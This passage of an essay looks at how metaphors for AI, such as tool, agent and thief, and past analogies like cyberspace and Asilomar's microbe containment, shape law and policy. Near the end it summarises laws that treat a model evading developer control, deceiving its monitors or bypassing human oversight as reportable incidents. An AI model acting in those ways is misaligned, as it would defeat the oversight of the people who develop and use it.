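The public mostly compared AI to things they use, whereas people who write about AI policy often compare it to things that governments regulate or fear. The 55 comparisons that Maas collected for the Institute for Law & AI include weapons, strategic assets, pollutants and legal persons, none of which was among the survey's eleven largest groups. The 55 don't include search engines or libraries, which together made up about one in seven survey answers.

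Maas sorts the comparisons into five groups:

| What the comparison describes | Examples |
|---|---|
| What AI is | Brain, black box, alien |
| How it works | Agent, pattern-matcher, evolutionary process |
| How people relate to it | Tool, animal, slave |
| What people use it for | Adviser, judge, weapon |
| Its side effects | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions |

"Agent" and "tool" are in different groups, so in this scheme a system can be both, pursuing a goal while people own it and use it as a tool. Maas also lists the concerns that each comparison raises. "Tool" draws attention to reliability and engineering, and "agent" to incentives, the gap between what someone asks for and what the agent does, and harm from many agents interacting. The catalogue doesn't record how often people use each comparison, and some entries, such as "labor substitute", are predictions more than metaphors.

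Other researchers have studied the metaphors in particular documents. *Metaphors for AI*, a review in Making Science Public by Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, describes several of these studies. Researchers found that the media describe AI as a human, an animal or a natural force, and its development as a war, a race or a dance. They found blander metaphors, such as journeys and tools, in the European Union's AI Act. UNESCO's guidance on AI in education describes systems that ingest, reason and coach.

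Nerlich found no detailed analysis of the metaphor in "AI agent", or of safety terms such as "guardrails". Her review quotes a short comment on "guardrails" by Jack Stilgoe, who responded to a warning that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path by asking whether it would be better to take a different path. A guardrail keeps a car on the road, so the word implies that the road is worth following.

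Nerlich argues in *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, published on Making Science Public, that the language around AI moved from hype to criticism between 2024 and 2025. Her 2024 list contains crystal balls, oracles, Swiss army knives and digital colleagues. Her 2025 list has funhouse mirrors, snake oil and a "colonising loudspeaker". She sees the images becoming less magical and more mundane, and their focus shifting from what AI does for users to what it does to society.

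Part of this shift probably comes from how she made the lists. She compiled both with Claude's help, but drew the first from public discussion and the second from academic papers, which are often written by professional critics. Nerlich (2024) called pollution metaphors "quite widespread" in April 2024, four months before the first list. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, comparisons with a god became more common up to August 2024. Scholars may have lost interest in magical metaphors while the public kept using them.

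Studies of texts are also hard to compare because researchers use different labels. One researcher reports "conflict" metaphors in political speeches, another "war" and a third "battle", and all three may mean the same thing. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, proposes a shared list of 49 frames. Stone took 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database that pairs subjects with the images people use for them, and grouped similar images, so that "battlefield" and "invading a territory" both became WAR. Stone then checked the groups against 82 published studies of political language and added subdivisions, such as RACE within JOURNEY.

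An analyst can ask what each frame emphasizes and omits. WAR implies an opponent and a victory, which can rally people but makes compromise look like weakness. RACE implies a finish line and may lead policymakers to neglect what happens after someone wins.

Stone has not yet tested whether two people using the list would classify the same text in the same way, and there are signs that they might not. One example of WAR is "Deploying AI Safety", but software companies use "deploy" to mean putting a program into use. The tool, agent and escape metaphors would also be hard to classify. The list has no frame for an agent as such, and "The model escaped its cage" could go under ANIMAL, CONTAINER or POLICING. The coder's choice would determine whether a study found a frightening animal or a badly made container.

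### Which came first, the metaphor or the opinion?

Cheng and colleagues also asked how far people trusted AI to be accurate, beneficial and safe, and how willing they were to rely on it or share information with it. The date and the person's gender, race, age and frequency of AI use explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups explained another 3 per cent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6 per cent. The results for willingness to use AI were similar but slightly weaker. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than average, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

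The metaphors themselves therefore explained little. The scores explained more, but partly because they measured opinions directly. Someone who writes that AI is like a wise friend "because it knows a lot and can give very helpful advice" has already partly answered the later question about accuracy.

A correlation also doesn't show what caused what. An illustrator who calls AI a thief and opposes it could have reached that position in at least three ways. She may have read so often that AI companies steal that she came to see AI as a crime. She may have lost commissions to image generators, come to hate them, and chosen the harshest word available. Or she may have discovered that a company trained a model on her drawings without asking, which led her both to oppose AI and to call it a thief. The metaphor changed her mind only in the first case, but her survey answers would be the same in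 all three.

The same problem affects surveys on regulation. Bullock and colleagues analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults. Its measure of perceived risk averaged people's agreement with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Among people with similar backgrounds and levels of trust, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI development and 0.59 higher on support for banning some advanced AI.

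These links are much stronger than any that a metaphor experiment has produced, but they don't show that a frightening metaphor would win support for a ban. The survey didn't ask about metaphors, and the experiments suggest that much of the link isn't causal. In the 2019 meta-analysis of political metaphors, changing a few words moved beliefs by 0.27 standard deviations on average. If the link in the AIMS survey were entirely causal, a change of that size in perceived risk would raise support for a ban by 0.27 × 0.59, or about 0.16. In the meta-analysis, changing the words moved attitudes by only 0.03. The comparison is rough because those experiments were about other subjects, but the gap is wide. People who already distrust a technology may both rate it as dangerous and want to ban it.

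Panel data, which come from questioning the same people repeatedly, would show which change came first. Suppose that researchers measure each person's trust in AI, *T*, and record whether the person calls AI a thief (*M* = 1) or not (*M* = 0), then ask again three months later:

$$T_{\text{later}} = a + b\,T_{\text{now}} + c\,M_{\text{now}}$$

The number *c* measures the difference in later trust between people who trust AI equally now but describe it differently. If it is negative, those who call AI a thief later lose more trust than the others. The researchers would also test the reverse, whether people with low trust now are more likely to adopt the thief metaphor later. Even then, a third factor could affect the result, such as news of a lawsuit that reaches mainly people who already talk about theft.

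Studying the thief metaphor would require a very large panel. Only 57 of the 11,790 answers compared AI to a thief, so a panel of 1,000 people would include about five who made the comparison, and finding 200 would take about 41,000 people. The assistant and search engine metaphors would be more practical to study.

Random assignment, as in Hou and colleagues' experiments with matched texts, removes the remaining doubt about cause. For example, half the participants could read that AI companies "stole" artists' work and half that they "used it without permission". Earlier opinions or lost commissions could not then explain an average difference between the groups. A metaphor that people read once may still matter less to them than one they thought of themselves, so researchers could ask participants a month later to describe AI in their own words. If readers of "stole" were more likely than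 the other group to mention thieves, they would at least have retained the metaphor.

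## How metaphors shaped policy for earlier technologies

Judges, officials and scientists make many of the decisions about a new technology, and they may use the same metaphor for decades, far longer than any experiment lasts. In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas argues that a metaphor can affect a technology at five stages, from its invention to its treatment in court.

| Stage | What a metaphor may affect | One of Maas's examples |
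|---|---|---|
| Invention | Which ideas attract engineers and money | Electric cars as a "computer on wheels" |
| Study of impacts | Which specialists take an interest | Software code as a kind of legal text |
| Agenda | Whether anyone thinks the issue needs a policy | "Killer robots" |
| Policymaking | Which problems and remedies come to mind | Nanotechnology as the next asbestos |
| Legislation and courts | Which existing law applies | Search engines as newspaper editors |

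Maas gives most of these examples a sentence or two and takes them from other scholars, so they are a better guide to where a metaphor might matter than proof that it did. A Soviet example about tools and agents shows how hard it is to tell whether a metaphor shaped policy. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigners denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to describe computers as "tools to think with" instead of "thinking machines". Many of these scientists worked on managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The United States had started a $1 billion programme to build "machines that think" in 1983.

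The tool metaphor may have influenced Soviet research, but the political campaign came first. A scientist who avoided comparing machines with minds may have done so only to stay out of trouble. The campaign also did little harm to early Soviet computers, which the state wanted. To separate a metaphor's influence from other causes, it helps to ask what else could explain the outcome and whether the same people had another metaphor available.

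### Cyberspace as a place

In 1990, John Perry Barlow and Mitchell Kapor announced the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, in a manifesto that borrowed the word "cyberspace" from William Gibson's science fiction. Some early enthusiasts reasoned that if the internet was a place of its own, no territorial government had authority over it. Less than a decade later, courts were using the same metaphor to treat websites as private land, as Lemley (2002) observed in *Place and Cyberspace*. The US military described cyberspace as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas credits this description with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command, though armed forces that depend on computer networks would have had reason to defend them even without the metaphor.

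The idea of the internet as a place therefore supported freedom from government when people pictured a frontier, private property when they pictured a plot of land, and a military command when they pictured a battlefield. Maas quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on two other metaphors. She points out that "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew by itself, while "Information Superhighway" suggests public money and federal rules.

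Picturing servers as land had practical consequences because American law has different trespass rules for land and movable property. A landowner can sue someone who walks across a field without permission, even if the walker does no damage. The owner of a movable thing, or chattel, must show that the interference caused some harm. A server, the computer that stores a website or handles email, is a chattel, so its owner must prove harm unless a court treats it as land.

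In 1999 the auction site eBay sued Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees whose website let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. To build its database, Bidder's Edge ran a program that queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, between 1 and 2 per cent of the requests eBay received. eBay had allowed this for 90 days while the companies negotiated a licence, but they could not agree on how the program should search. eBay then blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got round the block by sending its queries through other organisations' computers.

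eBay compared the queries to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check a competitor's prices. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), called this analogy graphic but inappropriate. For it to be accurate, Judge Ronald Whyte wrote, the robots would have to make up fewer than two in every hundred customers, get in nobody's way and be invisible. Yet he soon made a similar comparison himself. If eBay were a brick-and-mortar auction house with limited seating, he reasoned, it could keep the seats for bidders and turn away people, or robots, who did not mean to bid. He ordered Bidder's Edge to stop its automated searches until the trial.

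The auction house comparison probably mattered more to the remedy than to the finding of harm. eBay had not shown that the searches disrupted its service or lost it customers, so the judge relied mainly on the danger that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge and overload the system. That argument doesn't depend on comparing the system to a building, since callers can overload a telephone exchange too. But the judge accepted that there was little precedent for an injunction against continuing interference with movable property, while such orders were routine for land, and the comparison helped him justify one here. He also drew on patent law, so he might have granted the injunction without the comparison.

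eBay's commercial interests explain the lawsuit better than any metaphor does. *eBay and Database Protection* (Baron, 2000), a Stanford business school case study, describes the company's database as a strategic asset and sites like Bidder's Edge as a threat to its value. eBay originally claimed copyright infringement too, and it sought the injunction on nine grounds, though the judge granted it on trespass alone. With so much at stake, eBay would have looked for a legal theory whatever people called the internet, but the metaphor may have helped the trespass claim succeed.

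It also helped the theory spread. The judge had remarked in passing that the law gives nobody a right to use even a small part of another's property. According to Lemley, later courts relied on this remark instead of the finding that harm was likely. One was the California Court of Appeal, in a dispute between the chipmaker Intel and its former engineer Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi. Over 21 months, Hamidi had sent six emails criticising Intel's employment practices to as many as 35,000 staff addresses. He evaded Intel's attempts to block him, but he breached no security, did not slow its computers, and removed anyone who asked from his list. The Court of Appeal upheld an order forbidding him to send more.

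The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision by four votes to three in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Richard Epstein, a law professor writing for several industry groups, had urged the court to protect servers as it protects land. The majority replied that "[m]etaphor is a two-edged sword", noting that people also call the internet the "Net", which brings to mind a fisherman's movable property. Treating the servers as land would not have been enough for Intel anyway, because in California an electronic signal that crosses someone's land is not a trespass unless it does physical damage. Intel would also have needed the court to imagine the emails as "tiny messengers" running through the hallways of its computers.

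The majority made its own comparisons, reasoning that an unpleasant letter does not injure the mailbox and an intrusive call does not injure the telephone. Justice Brown, dissenting, compared Intel's system to a car, a toothbrush, a head of livestock and a mooring buoy, among other things. The court in the eBay case could also have used the telephone metaphor. Lemley considers it almost literal, because most people at the time reached the internet through a modem on a telephone line.

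The courts favored the comparison to land in 2000 and the comparison to the telephone in 2003, but the facts had also changed. The hundred thousand commercial queries a day in the eBay case put a load on the system that the six mailings in the later case did not, and banning a critic's emails raised questions of free speech. The majority in 2003 reconciled the two cases by reading the eBay decision as one about threatened harm to computers. It left any broader protection to the legislature, because scholars disagreed about how that would affect the internet. According to *Cyberproperty in the United States*, a later review of these cases, the wider issue remained largely open even after the ruling.

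Dan Hunter, one of the scholars the court cited, thought the place metaphor had become too firmly established to remove. He warned that it was leading courts to divide the internet into private plots and create an "anticommons", in which so many owners can refuse access that nobody can make good use of the whole. For example, a search engine that needed permission from millions of website owners could hardly operate.

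Lemley agrees with Hunter about the damage but puts more of the blame on the courts. The courts assumed that every place must have a private owner, although public roads and parks do not, and that owners may exclude whomever they like, although the law often limits that right. They also took the idea of visiting a website too literally. The visitor's computer only sends a request, and the site's computer, which its owner has set up to answer the public, sends back a page.

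Courts have been more careful with other metaphors. In 1997, the US Supreme Court considered a law against indecent material online and had to choose between two comparisons that Lemley describes. If the internet was like a bookshop or library, such material was largely legal, but if it was like broadcasting, the government could restrict it. The Court listed three reasons for regulating broadcasting more strictly (a long history of regulation, scarce frequencies, and programmes that reach people who did not ask for them) and found that none applied online. This was in effect an entailment check, and it supports Hricik's view in *Reading Too Much Into Nothing* (2004) that metaphors influence courts but do not control them. Hricik quotes a court that called the internet a highway, a shopping mall and a telephone system in one passage, using each comparison for a different feature.

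### Escaping microbes

In biology, "escape" was once close to a literal description of the danger. By the early 1970s, researchers had learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that one would have given bacteria new forms of antibiotic resistance, and the other would have joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy. The fear, as *Trust in Science* explains, was that microbes are small and difficult to handle, and can multiply and spread once they reach a suitable environment.

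In February 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work go ahead under two principles. Researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strictness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement described four levels, each adding to the one before:

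| Estimated risk | Physical barriers and procedures | Microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing strains, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, lower air pressure inside than outside | Strains with an impaired ability to multiply outside |
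| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested strains whose growth researchers can confine to the laboratory |

Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

The participants expected the biggest gain in safety to come from the microbes themselves. Researchers could use bacteria too fastidious to survive in nature, and carry the new DNA in plasmids or viruses that could grow only in those bacteria. The two kinds of barrier work on different steps of an accident:

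$$P(\text{spread}) = P(\text{release}) \times P(\text{survival and growth} \mid \text{release})$$

Cabinets and airlocks lower the chance of release, and weakened strains lower the chance that a released microbe survives and multiplies. The overall risk is the product of these two chances, so making either one a thousand times smaller reduces the risk by the same factor. The statement therefore allowed weaker physical barriers if researchers could document large improvements in the safety of the strains.

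Researchers could also test these barriers. The statement said they should rigorously check that a strain was "disarmed" before relying on it. It also called for research into how laboratory bacteria fare outside the lab, which biologists knew little about. Its risk levels were provisional, to be raised or lowered with experience. The US National Institutes of Health adopted guidelines in 1976 that likewise combined physical barriers with weakened strains.

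A microbe that gets out of a laboratory resembles an escaped tiger in some ways. It is outside its barrier, it may live and breed there, and people may be unable to recapture it. But it did not want to leave, and the rest of the culture is still in the flask. The Asilomar recommendations relied only on the parts of the comparison that were true. They guarded against spills, aerosols and careless pipetting, and did not assume that the microbe would try to escape. The most important remedy was to change the organism so that it could not live outside the laboratory, which the image of a cage does not readily suggest.

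Existing practice explains much of this without any metaphor. The lowest level copied the procedures of clinical laboratories, and engineers had already designed facilities like those at the highest level to hold very infectious agents. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that many of the people doing the new experiments were biochemists, who especially needed written rules because they had less experience with biological hazards than microbiologists. Scientists also had an interest in resuming their research, and graded containment let them do so.

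Containment left other concerns unanswered. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, people also asked whether moving genes between species was ethical and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of humans. A better safety cabinet will not reassure someone who believes that an organism should not exist. Containment also does not stop people who mean to release a germ. States dealt with that danger separately in the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

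The wording of the 1974 letter may also have affected how much control scientists thought they had over the technology. Ceccarelli (2018), in *CRISPR as agent*, compared the letter with a 2015 appeal about CRISPR, a newer method of editing genes. Two of the letter's signatories also co-wrote the appeal. In the letter, those acting are almost always scientists, who "construct", "create" and "join" DNA, or choose not to. In the appeal, the technology itself "offers", "holds" and "provides", and a family of CRISPR techniques "is revolutionizing" biology. Ceccarelli argues that presenting a technology as an agent makes its development seem inevitable and discourages scientists from thinking they can control it.

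That worry is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show that it came true. Both appeals led to international meetings, and the 2015 appeal strongly discouraged making heritable changes to human embryos in the clinic. Ceccarelli studied the texts, not their readers, and acknowledges that the newer wording may reflect doubts scientists already had. They had some reason to doubt, since by then anyone could buy a CRISPR kit online for $150. The agent metaphor may have made restraint seem harder, or scientists may have adopted it because restraint had become harder.

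### Asbestos, modified crops and weapons

According to Maas, analogies with asbestos and genetically modified organisms significantly influenced early debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. The two analogies suggest different problems. Asbestos was a useful material whose fibres lodged in workers' lungs and caused disease decades later, so comparing nanotechnology to it suggests testing what people inhale, protecting factory staff and deciding who will pay. The comparison with genetically modified crops, which faced public hostility in many countries, suggests labels, early consultation and attention to whom people trust.

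Scientists can check how far the asbestos analogy holds. Some carbon nanotubes are long, thin and durable, much like asbestos fibres, and animal experiments can show whether they do similar damage. Many other nanomaterials, however, are not fibres. The analogy with crops is mostly about how the public will react, so toxicologists cannot test it. An idea that competed with both analogies was "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. That danger would call for a ban or strict containment instead of safety tests.

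Recent events may explain the choice of analogy. Asbestos and modified crops had been expensive controversies, and officials and companies had good reason to avoid another. Toxicologists already studied dust and soot, and would probably have tested inhaled nanoparticles without the asbestos analogy. Maas also claims only that the analogies influenced debate, which is a weaker claim than that they influenced rules.

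Maas cites an argument that framing the issue around gruesome injuries helped campaigners win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind in 1995, and many banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

The names may be part of the reason. "Blinding laser" literally describes what the weapon does to its victim, while "killer robot" describes the attacker and brings to mind a machine from a film. An autonomous weapon also need not cause a distinctive injury, since a missile does the same damage whether a soldier or a program chose the target. Campaigners who want to stress what is special about these weapons therefore have to talk about who made the decision, which is harder to show in a photograph than an injury.

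But the weapons differed in more than their names. Blinding lasers are a narrow category, and armies could give them up without losing much. Mines had already maimed many civilians, and campaigners could bring those victims before the cameras. Autonomous weapons are hard to define, and the states best able to build them expect a military advantage from them. Lawyers have also compared them to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and Maas notes that these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. A better name might have helped the campaign, but its opponents would have had the same reasons to resist.

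### History without a control group

It is hard to isolate the effect of the cyberspace metaphor on California law because there is no comparable state where nobody used it. The nearest substitute is a single lawsuit that passes through several courts, because the facts and most of the law stay the same. In the Intel case, the Court of Appeal and three Supreme Court justices thought that Hamidi had trespassed, while the other four justices did not. But the judges may also have differed in how much they valued property rights. Justice Brown accused the majority of "antipathy toward property rights", and a judge who cares a great deal about property may find it natural to see a server as land. The metaphor could then be a result of the judge's opinion, just as an illustrator may call AI a thief because they already hate it.

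Another problem is that scholars who write about metaphors look for cases where a vivid phrase accompanied a policy. A fair test would also count phrases that caught on but changed nothing, and rules that officials made without a vivid phrase. "Killer robots" is one of the few examples in Maas's work that failed to change policy.

Small effects can still matter when only a few people decide. Suppose that a metaphor has the average effect found in experiments on political topics, a *d* of 0.11, which moves an undecided person's chance of taking one side from 50 to 54.4 per cent. If seven undecided judges vote independently, the chance of a majority for that side becomes

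$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.544^{k}\, 0.456^{7-k} \approx 0.60$$

That is a gain of nearly 10 points, about twice the effect on each judge. The real gain is probably smaller, because judges hear the other side's metaphors, argue with one another and seldom start out undecided. But the calculation shows how a metaphor with a weak effect on the public could still occasionally decide a court case.

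A metaphor's influence is easiest to see when it becomes part of a legal rule. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. It said that whether someone has authorised access to a computer depends on a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Lower courts have since had to decide whether a gate is up or down, even if a judge thinks a web page is only partly open. Zhong (2026) reports in *The Myth of Sufficient Technological Barriers* that these courts struggle with pages that are neither fully public nor fully private, such as those behind a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out programs), at an address that no search engine lists, or behind a leaked password. *The CFAA “Gates-Up-or-Down” Metaphor Is Baffling Courts* (2022) calls the metaphor opaque and questions whether it has any meaning.

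## Tool and agent in AI law

Legislators mostly treat an AI system as a thing when they decide who pays for harm it causes. But their rules on which dangers a developer must plan for and report often describe a system that acts, for instance by evading control or deceiving the people who monitor it. In 2025, California's governor signed a law of each kind within two weeks.

### Software as a product

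The European Union has taken the tool metaphor furthest. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The AI LEAD Act would do something similar in the United States. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, while older products stay under rules from 1985.

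Under the directive, a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

Unlike the maker of a hammer, the developer of a learning system may not know what it will do. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The preamble guides courts in reading the rules but is not itself a rule. If a system changes substantially because it keeps learning, the directive treats it as a new product from that moment, so the manufacturer can't object that the defect appeared after the sale.

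The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about a machine that few people understand. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. A court should also presume a defect if the product lacks a legally required means of recording its operation.

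Manufacturers keep some defences, including one that applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it. The directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, among other losses, but not purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas warned of this weakness in treating AI as a product, because harm to someone's fundamental rights may not look like harm to a consumer.

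### Part of the website

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake involved a purely financial loss. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

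The case is famous for an argument attributed to Air Canada, that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The wording comes from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who was describing what the airline's position implied and called it "a remarkable submission". According to Rivers, Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and had not explained why. This was a strange argument, because companies are generally liable for what their agents tell customers, so Moffatt's case would have been stronger if the chatbot had been an agent in the legal sense.

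Rivers instead treated the chatbot as part of the website, no different from a static page. To hold the airline liable, he also had to find that it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The ruling is a small claims decision, which other courts need not follow.

### Ruling out an excuse

California has since barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

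*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no examples of defendants who had succeeded with this defence, so the legislature was acting in advance. The analysis cited Air Canada as having attempted it, quoting a news report that attributed Rivers's paraphrase to the airline. It justified the bill with the tool metaphor, on the principle that people are responsible for harm "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use". Yet AB 316 defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The legislature therefore accepted that AI can be autonomous but barred defendants from using that autonomy as a defence.

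Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text of AB 316 has a paragraph, missing from the version that the committee analysed, that lets defendants present evidence on causation, on whether they could have foreseen the harm, and on other people's fault. Although a developer may not argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, it may still argue that no careful developer could have foreseen the harm. Much of the same evidence would support either argument, so the law may change fewer cases than its wording suggests. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the law does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

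### Denying that AI is a person

Other states have approached the problem through legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. A legal person need not be conscious or even alive, since corporations are legal persons. Idaho's 2022 law, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". It also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, but does not change the legal status of corporations.

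North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. In April, Tennessee's legislature sent its governor a similar bill that would become law unless he vetoed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee among four states that have passed such bills, but The Regulatory Review still listed the Tennessee bill as pending at the end of June.

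In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, calls AI "a man-made tool" that should have no more rights than a hammer. He also wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI, and gave self-driving cars as an example in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. A ban on personhood does little to prevent this, because a carmaker can argue that its software behaved unpredictably without claiming that the software is a person, and ruling out the car's liability doesn't make the company liable. AB 316 targets that excuse more directly.

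Some of these bills also declare that AI is not conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* rightly objects that this is a scientific and philosophical question that lawmakers can't resolve. They can decide legal questions, such as whom people may sue. The tool metaphor makes legal status and consciousness look like a single question, because a hammer has neither legal rights nor a mind.

### Electronic persons

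The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, argued that as robots gain autonomy, it makes less sense to treat them as "simple tools" in somebody else's hands. Ordinary liability rules require a person whose act or omission led to the harm. The resolution argued that if a robot learns from its own experience and does something unforeseeable, a victim may find no such person.

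In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was to make the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Robots have no money of their own, so someone else would have to fund any compensation.

More than 150 experts called the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" in an open letter, as Euronews (2018) reported. They thought Parliament had overestimated how unpredictable robots were and how much they could teach themselves, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also argued that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, an objection that RENFORCE Blog (2018) examines. This objection is less convincing against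 a status modelled on companies, which can owe money without having most human rights.

Critics also warned that the plan would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, Gizmodo reported. That would have depended on whom victims could claim from. Victims would be better off if they could claim from both the robot's fund and its maker, but if they could claim only from the fund, the maker's risk would be limited to the amount in it. The resolution did not choose between these arrangements, but the critics had reason to worry because another of its options would have limited the liability of manufacturers that paid into a fund.

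The resolution was more cautious than its reputation. It held that, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". It also proposed that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. Under this proposal, treating a robot as more of an agent would increase a person's liability. The EU never created electronic persons, and the 2024 directive instead leaves manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour.

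### Laws that describe what a model does

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The phrase helps to distinguish AI from ordinary software, but the act places duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, not on the systems themselves. EU negotiators agreed in spring 2026 to modify and simplify parts of the act, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

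California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses much stronger agent language. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

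One kind of catastrophic incident involves a model "[e]vading the control of its frontier developer or user". In another, a model acting without meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording lets officials compare a model's conduct with a crime without deciding whether a model can commit one. It doesn't specify how to treat intention, which murder and theft usually require.

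Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine its controls or monitoring. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

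Large developers must also assess the risk that a model they use internally will bypass human oversight. Product liability law largely does not cover such risks because it applies only once a product reaches the market.

SB 53 describes a model as acting, but it places every duty on people and companies. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that California's Attorney General can seek penalties from developers that break the law.

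New York's equivalent takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's wording on evasion, loss of control and deception, but generally requires reports within 72 hours. An earlier text had a broader provision, described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, under which a reportable incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this suggested a risk of critical harm. The amended act drops this provision, which would have been hard to apply to AI agents because they routinely take steps that nobody specifically requested.

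The amended act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. "Factor" is vague enough that a lawyer might try to include the model's own behaviour. The clause creates no new defence, and victims can't sue under the act, but it leaves room for developers to argue that the model was responsible, which California has tried to prevent.

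### One harm under both readings

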